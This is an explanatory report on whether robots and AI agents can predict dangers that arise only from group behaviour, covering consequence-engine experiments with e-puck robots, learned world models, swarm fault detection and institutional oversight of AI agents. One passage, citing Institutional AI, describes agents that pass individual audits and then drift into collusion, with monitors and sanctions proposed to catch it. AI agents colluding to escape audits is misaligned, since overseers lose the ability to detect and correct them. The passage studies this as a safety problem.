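# Can each agent in a group predict the dangers the group will cause?

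## What it takes for one agent to foresee a danger caused by the group

Engineers mostly test robots, self-driving cars and software agents one at a time. These tests show whether a single machine brakes soon enough or stays under its weight limit, but they show much less about what happens when many machines share a road, a warehouse or a computer network. In those settings, actions that are harmless on their own can combine to cause an accident. Researchers in robotics, control engineering and AI safety work on this problem. One idea is to give each machine a model of the whole group so that it can predict the danger and choose a different action.

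Suppose ten delivery robots, each weighing 60 kg, need to use a lift rated for 500 kg. Each robot checks that its own weight is below the limit and enters, so the lift ends up carrying 600 kg. Their sensors and arithmetic all worked, but the danger depended on the total weight, which no robot checked. A robot can foresee the overload by counting the robots already inside. Eight robots weigh 480 kg and nine weigh 540 kg, so a robot that finds eight inside waits for the next trip. If the tenth robot also counts, the lift is never overloaded.

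### The basic terms

Here, an agent is a robot, vehicle or program that senses its situation and chooses its own actions. This definition is broad because the subject ranges from small wheeled robots to large language models. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to keep the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they admit that the line is not always clear. A group is all the agents whose actions affect one another in a given case. The ten robots are a group at the lift door, and probably stop being one when they reach their separate floors.

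A local check is a safety test that an agent passes or fails on its own state and nearby surroundings alone. An emergent hazard is a danger that the agents' combined actions produce and that no agent's local check reveals. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put nearly the same idea into a formula. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy of agent $i$, meaning its rule for choosing actions, let $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ be all the policies running together, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a test that comes out true or false. A property is emergent when

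$$\mathcal{F}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N)$$

In the lift example, the right-hand side is "60 is at most 500" repeated ten times, which is true, while the left-hand side is "600 is at most 500", which is false. The formula also covers benefits, such as two robots together carrying a crate that neither could lift alone.

To show where such a mismatch comes from, Altmann and colleagues built small grid worlds with two agents. In one of them, each agent had to reach a target on the far side of a narrow gap between their starting points. The learning agents observed only four numbers, which gave their own position and that of the nearest target, so they could not see the other agent. Each agent's route works if it is alone on the grid, but both routes run through the same gap. They argue that the mismatch arises when a designer splits a goal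 for the whole system into separate goals for each agent, because the separate goals usually leave out part of the original.

An internal model is a representation inside an agent, often a simulator, that the agent uses to predict what will happen next. (Control engineers have long used the term more narrowly, for a set of equations describing the machine under control, in which the surroundings appear only as disturbances.) The roboticist Alan Winfield, who has done much of the work on using internal models for safety, describes in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014) a robot that simulates itself and its surroundings, tries each possible next move in the simulation, and rejects the moves that end badly. The prediction horizon is how far ahead an agent predicts, and Winfield leaves open how long it should be. The simulation has to run far enough ahead to reach the hazard, but not so far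 that the robot is still computing when it should be moving.

### Does "emergent" mean unpredictable?

On one common definition, which Altmann and colleagues cite from the philosopher Ted Honderich, an emergent property is "neither predictable from nor reducible to" the features of the parts. No agent could then predict an emergent hazard from what it knows about the others, because a hazard it could predict that way would not count as emergent. This follows from the meaning of the word, so it doesn't help anyone find out whether a robot can stay out of an overloaded lift.

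In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines emergence in a way that leaves open whether emergent facts can be predicted. He starts with a system of parts, each with its own state, and a rule that updates those states from one moment to the next. A large-scale fact about the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule, the starting state and any outside input, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly and looking at the result. Bedau acknowledges that this breaks with C. D. Broad, Stephen Pepper and Ernest Nagel, who tied emergence to unpredictability even for someone with complete knowledge of the parts.

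Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. That is the entire rule. Now start with the R pentomino, a certain pattern of five living cells, and ask whether it will grow for ever. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to run it. It throws off debris in all directions for 1,103 steps and then settles into a stable pattern that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Every step followed from the rule, and still nobody could read the ending off the beginning. (Bedau concedes that there was no proof that a shortcut is impossible, only a lot of experience of not finding one.)

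The work an agent must do to predict its group grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead it looks. Greater intelligence does not remove the need to go through the steps. Bedau argues that even an ideal calculator would have to simulate them, though it would do so faster. If things can enter from outside, or if chance plays a part, the agent needs to know about those too. For some questions about an unlimited future, no method exists. For example, a general-purpose computer can be built inside the Game of Life, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Safety questions usually cover a limited period, such as whether anything will collide in the next ten seconds, and a good enough simulation can answer them.

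An agent can learn how often a danger occurs more easily than it can predict a particular case. In a grid simulation such as Conway's Game of Life, someone can run thousands of random starting patterns and count how many soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. The count gives a reliable frequency, even though nobody can say in advance what a given pattern will do. In the same way, an agent might know that crowded lifts overload one time in five without being able to predict whether a particular lift will.

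Some philosophers object to Bedau's definition of weak emergence. One objection, which Bedau reports, is that watching a simulation unfold step by step is not prediction. For a robot, though, it counts as prediction if the simulation finishes before the real event. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts another objection, made by Jessica Wilson in 2013, that weak emergence describes the limits of our knowledge and nothing in the world itself. That may be a serious problem for a theory of what exists, but it matters little here because the question is what an agent can find out.

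From here on, this report uses "emergent" slightly more loosely than Bedau does, for an outcome that follows from what the parts do but may take a simulation to predict. The lift overload is not weakly emergent in his strict sense, because adding up ten weights is enough to predict it.

### Five requirements

For an agent to foresee an emergent hazard and stay out of it, five things have to go right.

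1. The agent must see the relevant facts. At the lift these are the number and weight of the robots inside, and a robot at the back of the queue may see neither.
2. It must know how the others behave. Seven robots inside leave room for one more, but not if two others are about to roll in at the same moment.
3. It must compute the outcome in time. For the lift that means before the doors close.
4. It must allow for the others predicting too. If all ten robots wait in the lobby, foresee an overload and hold back, the lift leaves empty; if each then expects the rest to hold back, all ten roll in.
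5. It must act on the forecast. A robot in the middle of a tight queue may have no way to turn round, and one with strict orders to deliver on time may board anyway.

All five apply to every case in the sections below. An agent that doesn't meet one of them may still avoid the accident, but only by luck or because something else prevents it.

The first three resemble problems Winfield describes with a robot's internal model. The sensors may miss something, so the simulation starts from a false picture. The simulator may be too crude, so a virtual robot misses an object the real one would hit. Or the simulation may not run far enough into the future. Winfield regards the sensing problem as unavoidable, since no animal or machine perceives perfectly, and thinks the other two call for careful design.

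A small driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how much the second requirement matters. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull to the left. Each convention works well on its own country's roads. When the two copies had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. This is one experiment with old models, and a person could have guessed the direction of the result. But training in correct driving made the pair far worse, because each copy learned a rule that the other did not follow.

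Computing time limits prediction more than the lift example suggests. Winfield mentions a humanoid robot whose internal simulation, on a workstation-grade computer, ran at about a quarter of real speed. At that rate, predicting ten seconds ahead takes forty seconds, so the forecast arrives half a minute after the event. That figure is from 2012 and the robot's body was unusually complicated, so a simple wheeled robot on a modern chip should do far better. Adding more neighbours to the simulation slows it down again.

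The fourth and fifth requirements have no counterpart in that list of errors. They are needed because the neighbours may make forecasts too, and because an agent may foresee a danger without being able to prevent it. Suppose only the ninth robot in the queue can count. It correctly foresees the overload and stays out, but the tenth robot takes its place and the lift still carries 540 kg.

### Three answers

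*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) proposes a robot that foresees danger by continuously running an internal simulation of itself, its environment and the other moving things nearby. Winfield calls the part that works out what each action would lead to a consequence engine. Designers do not have to list every hazard beforehand, because a robot that can simulate a hole in the floor can avoid one that nobody told it about. However, such a robot is hard to certify. Winfield writes that a safety system is worthless unless someone can formally show it to be safe, and concedes that this may be possible only for parts of the machine.

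Control theorists start with a proof that the group will be safe. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) describes a method that keeps each robot's existing controller and changes its commands only as much as needed to guarantee that no two robots collide. The guarantee holds only if the robots start clear of one another and their commands, taken together, stay within a permitted set (*Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*, 2019). At the lift, the equivalent would be a rule that robots board one at a time and only when seven or fewer are inside. A robot can follow that rule without forecasting anything, because whoever wrote it worked out the loads in advance, assuming that every robot weighs 60 kg.

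The remaining answer is to put safety in shared institutions and oversight. Real lifts already work this way. The European Union's rules, in *Annex I Essential Health and Safety Requirements* (2014), require a design that prevents a normal start when the rated load is exceeded, so passengers don't have to count each other. Hammond and colleagues argue that AI agents need something similar, because even capable agents that each serve their owners faithfully and have almost the same goals can end in disaster together. Their suggestions include identity tags for agents, ways of undoing what an agent has done, and automatic stops like those that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices move too fast.

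Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed scheme in *Institutional AI*. They hold that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default", and worry that agents could pass every individual audit and then drift into collusion through repeated dealings with one another. Their remedy is a "governance graph", a public map of the standings an agent can have (fined or suspended, for example) and of the behaviour that moves it from one to another. A monitor reads the logs of what agents do and say, and a controller imposes the penalties. If $u_i$ is what agent $i$ gains from an action and $S_i$ is the sanction for it, the agent is left with $u_i - S_i$. Once the sanction exceeds the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule, breaking it leaves the agent worse off. For this to work, the monitor must catch the violations, but no agent has to understand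 the group.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) gives the example of a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning of whales in the area. Ninety turn back with nothing, while ten carry on and come home with a catch. The captains who turned back had all the foresight they needed, but they lost a day's income by acting on it. Bariach and Law therefore call for as much investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents meet as in the agents themselves. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, written after a group of agents had organised itself inside a test environment that summer, would divide oversight among several institutions with different powers rather than give it to a single authority.

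These camps partly agree. Bariach and Law call training safe individual agents essential, and Hammond and colleagues list modelling other agents among their research priorities, especially for situations where agents have little or no chance to talk. They disagree mostly about who should do the predicting: the agent as it acts, a designer beforehand, or an outside body that can see the whole group.

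## A robot that simulates its neighbours before it moves

Putting the forecast inside the robot is the answer researchers can test most directly. Blum and colleagues did this with six e-pucks, which are miniature two-wheeled robots, in a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. One, the smart robot, had to get from one end to the other. The other five drove straight ahead at fixed speeds and swerved when their infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. These five represented pedestrians looking at their phones.

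Only the smart robot had a consequence engine, which goes through four steps every half second.

1. It takes the current position and heading of every robot and loads them into its simulator, along with the corridor walls.
2. For each action the robot could take next, it runs the simulator about ten seconds forward. An action here means "drive to this point", with the points forming a grid over the corridor. The simulated neighbours move too, and swerve whenever they get close to something.
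3. It marks an action as dangerous if another robot comes within 0.22 m of the smart robot at any moment of the simulated run.
4. It passes the marked list to the robot's controller, which picks the best action from the rest.

The best action is the one with the highest value. Each point on the grid has a base value, which is higher towards the far end of the corridor and along its centre line. A dangerous action loses 100 times the highest base value on the grid. If base values range from 1 to 10, marking the most attractive point as dangerous lowers its value to −990, so the robot would choose even the worst safe point instead. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield compares the engine to a governor because it only vetoes actions and leaves the robot's own controller to choose.

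### Why extending each robot's course is not enough

The simulator can predict how neighbours will swerve because its virtual robots have virtual sensors and run the same avoidance program as the real ones. A simpler robot could steer clear of the straight line ahead of each neighbour, but that works only for a second or two. An e-puck at its top speed of about 0.1 m/s covers a metre in ten seconds, and the corridor is only a metre wide, so many of the neighbours will meet a wall or each other in that time. Suppose two of them are heading straight for each other on the left side. If both kept going straight, they would meet on the left and the right side would stay clear. But both swerve, and one may end up on the right, where the smart robot was going to pass.

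The experiment involved limited interaction between the smart robot and its five neighbours. The neighbours sense things only a few centimetres away, and the safety distance is 22 cm, so a neighbour reacts to the smart robot only when the two are already closer than the safety distance. In any future that the engine classifies as safe, the neighbours therefore behave much as if the smart robot were not there. The engine had to predict correctly how they bounced off the walls and off one another.

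### Three hundred seconds of simulation in half a second

The simulator, an off-the-shelf program called Stage, ran on an ordinary laptop at about 600 times real time. With a decision every 0.5 seconds, that gives

$$600 \times 0.5\ \text{s} = 300\ \text{s}$$

of simulated time per decision, or 30 actions of 10 seconds each. A grid of 6 by 5 points over the whole arena would use all of it and leave nothing for running a doubtful case again.

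Blum and colleagues saved time by using an area of attention around the robot. The engine ignores destinations and neighbours outside this area. The area extends less far behind the robot than in front, which they compare to the field of attention of prey animals. They chose its size and shape by trial in simulation and did not try to optimise them. With this area, the engine needed an average of 9.1 simulations per decision in the real runs. At 15 seconds each, the longest they allowed, these would take about 137 of the 300 seconds.

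Adding more neighbours of the same simple type takes little extra computation, because Stage handles large numbers of robots well. Adding more choices takes much more. In each simulation, the smart robot sticks to one action for the whole run, although the real one can switch actions every half second. If the engine allowed for one switch partway through, it would have to simulate 30 × 30 = 900 futures instead of 30. Simulating 10 seconds of each would take 15 seconds of computing time. Blum and colleagues leave this problem open.

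### How far ahead to look

At these speeds, ten seconds of warning gives the robot about a metre to get out of the way. One drawback of looking much further ahead is that errors grow. When the researchers compared predicted paths with real ones, the typical error rose steadily with the length of the forecast, mostly because the tracking system's coordinates were misaligned with the arena by about 3°.

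The other drawback would remain even with a perfect simulator. In a crowded corridor almost any course leads to a close encounter eventually, so a long enough simulation marks every action as dangerous. Some invented numbers show how quickly this happens. Suppose each action has a chance $p$ per second of bringing another robot too close, and the robot has $n$ actions to choose from. If the dangers are independent, the chance that all $n$ actions look dangerous over $T$ seconds is

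$$\left(1-(1-p)^T\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 9$, this is about 2% for a horizon of 10 seconds, 68% for 30 seconds and 98% for a minute. Most of those alarms are false, because the robot would have changed course long before the encounter.

Blum and colleagues describe a robot in this position as "effectively paralyzed". Their scoring rule suggests that it would instead head for its goal as if it had run no simulation, which may be worse. If every action gets the same penalty, the base values alone determine the ranking.

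To address this, they adjusted the horizon separately for each action, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If a simulated action turns out safe, the engine simulates 50% further ahead next time. If it turns out dangerous, the engine cuts the horizon by 20% and immediately reruns the simulation. Suppose an action would lead to a close encounter in ten seconds. The engine detects the danger at horizons of 15 and 12 seconds, but at 9.6 seconds the simulation ends before the encounter and the action is accepted. As described, the rule finally rejects an action only when the danger is less than 7.5 seconds away, which still leaves a slow robot time to turn. They also mention the option of penalising distant dangers less than near ones.

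### What happened in the corridor

The researchers ran the smart robot from the same starting positions with the engine and without it. Without the engine, it drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something. They did this 54 times with real robots and 88 times with simulated ones.

| Average per run | Real, no engine | Real, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
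|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Run time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

"Time in danger" is the share of the run in which another robot was within 0.22 m. With real robots, the engine cut it by more than 90%, but the robot travelled 37% farther and took 61% longer. The setting was demanding because the protected circle around the robot was 0.44 m across in a corridor 1 m wide. Earlier trials had suggested that if the circle's radius was much more than 0.2 m, the robot could no longer find a way between the others.

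The gap between 0.3% and 2.0% gives a rough idea of what an imperfect simulator costs. In the simulated runs, the engine's simulator and the world it predicted were the same program. (Simulated robots did sometimes get stuck on walls, in 10 to 20% of runs, and the researchers left those runs out. Real robots move too unevenly to get stuck like this.)

The robot without the engine avoided collisions, so the experiment measured how much space the robot kept around itself, not how many accidents it prevented. That robot also could not keep 22 cm clear because it could not sense that far, whereas the engine knew where every nearby robot was. Some of the gain may therefore come from sensing further. Blum and colleagues did not test a third robot that had the engine's information about positions but just extended each neighbour's course in a straight line, so the experiment does not show how much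 the simulated interactions add.

### Two people and one hole

In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield describes an earlier experiment with the same engine that did depend on how a neighbour reacts to the robot. An e-puck had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, which was a marked square that the researchers had told it about. Another e-puck, playing a human who had not noticed the hole, drove straight towards it. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the engine chose safe actions as usual. Otherwise, it chose the action that was least bad for the human. When the engine predicted that the human would fall in, the robot left its route and drove into the human's path. Each time, the human's own avoidance program then made it swerve away from the hole.

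The researchers then added a second human, also heading for the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one human 16 times, both 3 times (9%) and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs. The 14 failures are odd because the robot clearly had time to save one human. Videos showed it setting off towards one, noticing the other, turning towards that one, and losing the time it needed to save either.

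The problem lay in how the robot chose between the two humans, not in its forecasts, since it turned towards each human because it had predicted that human's fall. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives a scale on which a safe outcome scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. Saving neither human scores 20. Saving either one scores 10, or 14 if the rescue involves a collision, so the two rescues tie. The robot itself used a weighted sum that also counted its distance from the goal and from the humans, so small movements could change which rescue scored better from one moment to the next. The sum gave no weight to finishing a rescue that the robot had already begun.

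A fixed order of priority would have stopped the dithering, and a small penalty for switching from one human to the other might have too. Winfield's team left out any rule for choosing because they wanted a balanced dilemma and thought such a rule was a matter for ethicists rather than engineers.

Dennis and colleagues later rebuilt the engine with an explicit priority order and checked it with a program that goes through every possible run. To keep the number of runs finite, they shrank the world to a 5-by-5 grid. They proved that whenever a human was in danger and the robot had a clear path to that human, the human did not fall. Their order put humans above the robot but did not rank one human above the other. The dilemma never came up, because whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole happened to lie between the robot and the second human. The proof therefore does not cover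 the situation in which the real robot dithered.

### What the robot did not have to work out for itself

In the corridor, the researchers supplied most of what was needed to meet the five requirements. An external motion-capture system tracked markers on top of the robots and sent out each robot's position 15 times a second. Tracking positions with a camera on the robot would be harder and less accurate, and would leave less computing power for the simulator.

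The engine also had each neighbour's response function, the rule that gives an agent's action for each situation it may face. All six robots were the same model, and the simulated ones ran the same code as the real ones. If a neighbour had a fault, its real path would drift from the simulated one, a mismatch that other researchers have used to detect faulty robots. People have no code to copy, though Blum and colleagues point out that simple rules describe pedestrians fairly well in some situations, such as walking along a pavement or fleeing in panic. They admit that the gap is large.

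Finally, only one robot was predicting. Its simulator gave every neighbour the plain avoidance program, so it could not represent a neighbour that was also planning ahead. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes a separate experiment in which two robots with prediction engines dodged towards each other one time in five.

### Learning how the neighbours behave

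More recent systems try to learn what Blum and colleagues programmed by hand. Valenti and Notarstefano (2026), in *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems*, let one robot learn another's response function while both are driving. The learner knows how a given command moves the other vehicle, but not when that vehicle will give which command. From two successive, slightly inaccurate position readings it works out what the command in between must have been. It feeds each such example into a statistical model that gives a best guess for new situations and a measure of how uncertain the guess is. Then it predicts the other vehicle's path and plans to stay at least

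$$2r + n_\sigma \sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(\hat{\Sigma}^{p})}$$

away from it. Here $r$ is the radius of a circle around each robot, the square root measures how spread out the predicted positions are, and $n_\sigma$ sets how cautious the robot should be. With a radius of 15 cm, a spread of 5 cm and $n_\sigma = 3$, the robot keeps 45 cm away. As the prediction gets less certain, the robot gives the other vehicle more room.

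Valenti and Notarstefano tested the method on simulated model cars and then on real ones in an indoor arena. The method does not need a copy of the neighbour's program. But it handles only one neighbour, and it assumes that this neighbour's commands depend only on its own position and heading. The learned model therefore cannot represent a car that brakes because the learner has cut in front of it, and in this respect it covers less than the hand-built simulator did.

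*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the simulators used to train robots to move through crowds often treat the crowd as a set of moving obstacles, or give everyone a fixed response to the robot. A better predictor cannot make up for this, because the reactions it would need to learn never occur in its training.

*NavThinker* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a learned consequence engine. Its robot chooses between going forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. A world model, a neural network trained to predict what the robot will see next, predicts the result of each action, including how people will move. The robot takes all four predictions into account before it acts. It needs only a depth camera, not motion capture. In simulated buildings with walking people, this look-ahead raised the share of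 successful trips from 43% to 56% and cut the share with a collision with a person from 47% to 39%. Further training that penalised the robot for getting close to people's predicted paths raised success to 59% but left the collision rate unchanged. The robot is not safe, since it still hit someone in about two runs in five, but the existing methods tested alongside it did no better.

They also ran several of these robots in the same building, with no communication between them. Look-ahead raised each robot's success rate from 14% to 29%. This probably overstates the benefit, since an older learned controller without look-ahead already succeeded 27% of the time. Look-ahead did very little for the group as a whole, as the share of runs in which every robot reached its goal rose only from 13.4% to 14.8%.

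It is also unclear how far ahead a learned model can be trusted. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested one on robot tasks that take 16 to 53 steps. When the model predicted five steps at a time, its predictions distinguished good actions from random ones only five to ten steps ahead, and robots that planned entirely from those predictions rarely finished a task. Stage, which had been given the right rules, did not have this problem over ten seconds.

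More accurate forecasts may not help a robot that moves among people. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build block towers in pairs while a robot drove around them in a space 3.5 m square. They tried five ways of predicting where people would go. Extending each person's current course gave the smallest average error at both sites, ahead of a neural network and a planner that assumed people would cooperate. Smaller errors did not make the teams more productive. A robot that ignored people altogether got more done than any of the others, though people found it less comfortable than the neural network. People also did less than the robot to avoid collisions, and at the site with the smaller robot they moved, on average, slightly towards a collision. So the case for simulating reactions,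 which is strong for e-pucks in a corridor, is weaker for people in a small room, at least with the models tried so far.

*MAWAM* (2026) describes a single model that chooses the actions of every robot in a team, so no robot has to predict its teammates. The model generates the next 24 steps for all the robots and predicts what each robot's cameras will see. The robots carry out the first eight steps, look again and replan. A shared model suits two robots lifting a box for the same owner, but not delivery robots from rival firms meeting at a lift.

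In *One Future, Every Robot* (Gazzaev, Gavrilov and Muravyov, 2026), each robot separately predicts the whole group's future. It uses its own recent history and short messages from its neighbours to predict ten facts about the swarm's near future, including how many robots will be colliding and whether the swarm will stay connected. The researchers trained the system on swarms of 10 and 18 robots, and it also worked in swarms of up to 108. Its errors were 28% smaller than those of a matched system that predicted raw positions and speeds, and 64 to 76% smaller when the swarm was larger or its communication links had a different pattern.

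Better predictions again did not lead to better choices. When Gazzaev and colleagues used their system to judge possible plans, its estimates of how well each plan would turn out had 45% less error than the matched system's, but the plans it picked fell just as far short of the best available. In a separate flight simulation, where each drone planned for itself, the swarm did about 5% better on a combined score for doing its task, staying connected and not colliding. No drones collided under any method, even a fixed flocking rule that made no predictions, so the test could not show whether predicting the swarm prevents collisions.

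## Robot swarms held back by a partly failed member

All of these predictions assumed that the neighbours were working, but in a group a partly failed robot can do more harm than a completely failed one. The best-studied case is a swarm, a group of simple robots with no leader, whose overall behaviour comes from each robot reacting to those nearby. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) analysed how one such swarm would behave if its robots failed in different ways.

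The robots have to find a beacon and surround it, as a swarm at sea might surround an oil spill. They don't know their own positions or the other robots' positions, and they use short-range radio to stay together. Each robot regularly broadcasts its name and the names of the robots it can hear. When robot A stops hearing robot B, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours still hear B. If the count is at or below a threshold, usually two or three, A treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm and turns round. Once it has regained its connections, it sets off in a random direction.

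A robot that can see the beacon raises its threshold to infinity, so it turns back whenever it loses any neighbour. Robots that cannot see the beacon turn back less readily. This difference makes the whole swarm creep towards the beacon.

### One dead motor

Winfield and Nembrini used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method in which the analyst lists everything that can break and works out on paper what each failure would do. They listed six faults in a single robot: failure of the motors, radio, obstacle sensors, beacon sensor, control software, or everything at once. They then considered what each fault would do to each of five swarm behaviours, such as staying together and moving to the beacon, assuming that each fault affected only a few robots.

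Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, 9 had a minor effect and 6 had a serious effect. All six involved a robot that could not travel but still transmitted. A robot that lost all power affected the swarm least, because it was only an obstacle for the others to drive around.

Suppose robot B's motors fail while its radio keeps working. Its neighbours start moving towards the beacon and lose contact with B. Few of the others can hear B either, so the neighbours turn back. The same thing happens on the next attempt, and B holds the swarm in place. Every healthy robot is following its rule correctly, and in a healthy swarm that rule stops robots from wandering off. Each robot checks whether it is still in touch with the others and finds that it is. The danger shows only in the swarm's lack of progress, which no robot measures.

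### Why a bigger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tried this with ten real e-pucks, using infrared signals instead of radio. Each robot drives forward and turns away from any robot that gets too close. If it has not had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the middle of the swarm, which it estimates from the infrared signals around it. A robot with dead motors still gives out infrared, so the other robots' estimates shift towards it.

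The researchers made one or two robots fail and timed how long the rest took to get away, with ten runs for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 s, in the 6 runs that succeeded |

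When two robots' motors failed, the swarm did not reach the beacon in four of ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

To estimate what would happen in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a model in which a swarm of $N$ robots works as long as at least $k$ of them do. If a robot runs for an average time of $1/\lambda$ before it fails, the chance that at least $k$ are still working after time $t$ is

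$$P(k,N,t)=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^{i}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)^{N-i}$$

Here $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the chance that any one robot is still working. They used an average running time of eight hours, which Carlson and Murphy had found by tracking 13 robots for two years. The swarm needed at least five working e-pucks to move towards the beacon, so $k=5$. With $N=10$, the swarm's reliability starts to fall quickly after about 100 minutes. In this version extra robots can only help, because they are spares.

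Anchoring changes that. A larger swarm is wider, with a diameter that grows as $\sqrt{N}$, and it is slower, with a speed that falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. To leave a broken robot behind, it has to travel half its own diameter on average. If $D$ and $C$ are constants for the swarm's spacing and speed, that takes

$$t=\frac{D\sqrt{N}}{2C/\sqrt{N}}=\frac{D}{2C}\,N$$

so the time to escape grows in proportion to the number of robots. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots gives 87.9 seconds per robot. The swarm of ten had coped with one broken robot but not reliably with two, so Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm of any size can stand 10% of its members failing, which makes $k=0.9N$.

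With these numbers, a swarm of 10 robots needs about 15 minutes to escape, and an average of 3% of its robots fail in that time. A swarm of 40 needs almost an hour, and an average of 11.5% fail, which is more than the swarm can tolerate. The formula gives a reliability of about 0.97 for 10 robots, 0.9 for 20, 0.5 for 40 and practically zero for 100. If the robots run for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, the swarm can grow to 70 before its reliability drops to 0.9.

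A real swarm of 40 might well do better than 0.5. The 10% tolerance comes from trials with only ten robots, and the model treats every breakdown as the worst kind, although some would be flat batteries that barely slow the swarm. The trend is more believable than the figures because it depends only on the escape time growing with the swarm while the tolerance does not. The trend also applies only where robots need one another to do the job. If each robot can do the job alone, the swarm mostly loses just the stuck robot's share of the work.

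An earlier formula from Winfield and Nembrini was even more pessimistic. It treated a single motor failure as a failure of the whole swarm. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of motor failure and a 1 in 10 chance of complete failure, it gave a best swarm size of three or four robots, which is fewer than the number of e-pucks needed to move towards the beacon.

### Checking a neighbour against its simulation

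Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system to find and deal with failed members. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) worked on how to find them. Each robot carries a simulator and a copy of its neighbours' program, much like the robot with the consequence engine, but uses them to check whether a neighbour is moving as a healthy robot would.

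Millard first tested one real e-puck robot with a slow left wheel, in a round arena 80 cm across. A separate computer tracked the robot, simulated a healthy one from the same starting point, and measured how far the real robot ended up from the average predicted position. The best threshold for this distance was 57 mm, which caught the most faults without any false alarms.

The simulation tracked the real robot well in open space. It drifted near the wall because the simulated infrared sensors were cruder than the real ones and the simulated robot turned away differently from the real one. A healthy robot could then look faulty. The computer restarted the simulation from the robot's real position at regular intervals to limit the drift. Five seconds was too short for the slow wheel to show, and fifteen allowed enough drift to increase false alarms. Ten seconds worked almost perfectly once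 Millard averaged the results over time to smooth out the jumps at the wall.

Forecasting a whole swarm this precisely proved too hard. Each encounter between robots adds uncertainty, and a neighbour may react to a robot that the observer cannot see. A faulty robot also spoils the forecasts for the healthy ones around it. Millard therefore gave up on prediction and had the robots check the recent past instead.

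Every five seconds, each robot replays the previous five seconds in its simulator. The other robots move as the observer and its neighbour recorded them, while the neighbour under test runs the healthy program. Thirty repeats give thirty slightly different end positions $e_1,\dots,e_{30}$. The detector puts a small bell-shaped bump $K$ on each and flags the neighbour if its real end position $v$ satisfies

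$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}K(v-e_i)<\alpha$$

The threshold $\alpha$ is the lowest value of the left-hand side across the thirty predicted positions. In effect, these positions mark out a patch of floor, and a robot that ends up outside it counts as faulty.

Millard tested this on ten simulated e-pucks that only had to stay together, with 100 runs for each fault.

| Fault | Median share of checks that caught it |
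|---|---|
| Both motors dead | 99% |
| One motor at half speed | 99% |
| Corrupted status messages | 97% |
| Motors cutting out now and then | 95% |
| Control program jumping between states | 93% |
| Sensor completely dead | 80% |
| Sensor blind to the front | 56% |

The detector therefore does best on the fault that holds a swarm back. It still caught at least 90% of faults when six of the ten robots were faulty. A method that treats the majority's behaviour as normal would fail in that case.

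The main weakness is false alarms, which occur in about 25% of checks on healthy robots. Each robot checks three neighbours on average, so a mostly healthy swarm of ten would raise seven or eight false alarms every five seconds. In one example, using the majority result of the last six checks removed all the false alarms but slowed detection.

Millard did not test the swarm version on real robots, which would probably do worse. The robots' internal simulator was the same program that simulated their world, so it could not drift as it had at the arena wall. Position readings were also accurate to about 1 mm. Errors of around 5 mm caused too many false alarms for the detector to be useful, and the e-puck's actual range sensor is off by an average of 2.4 cm.

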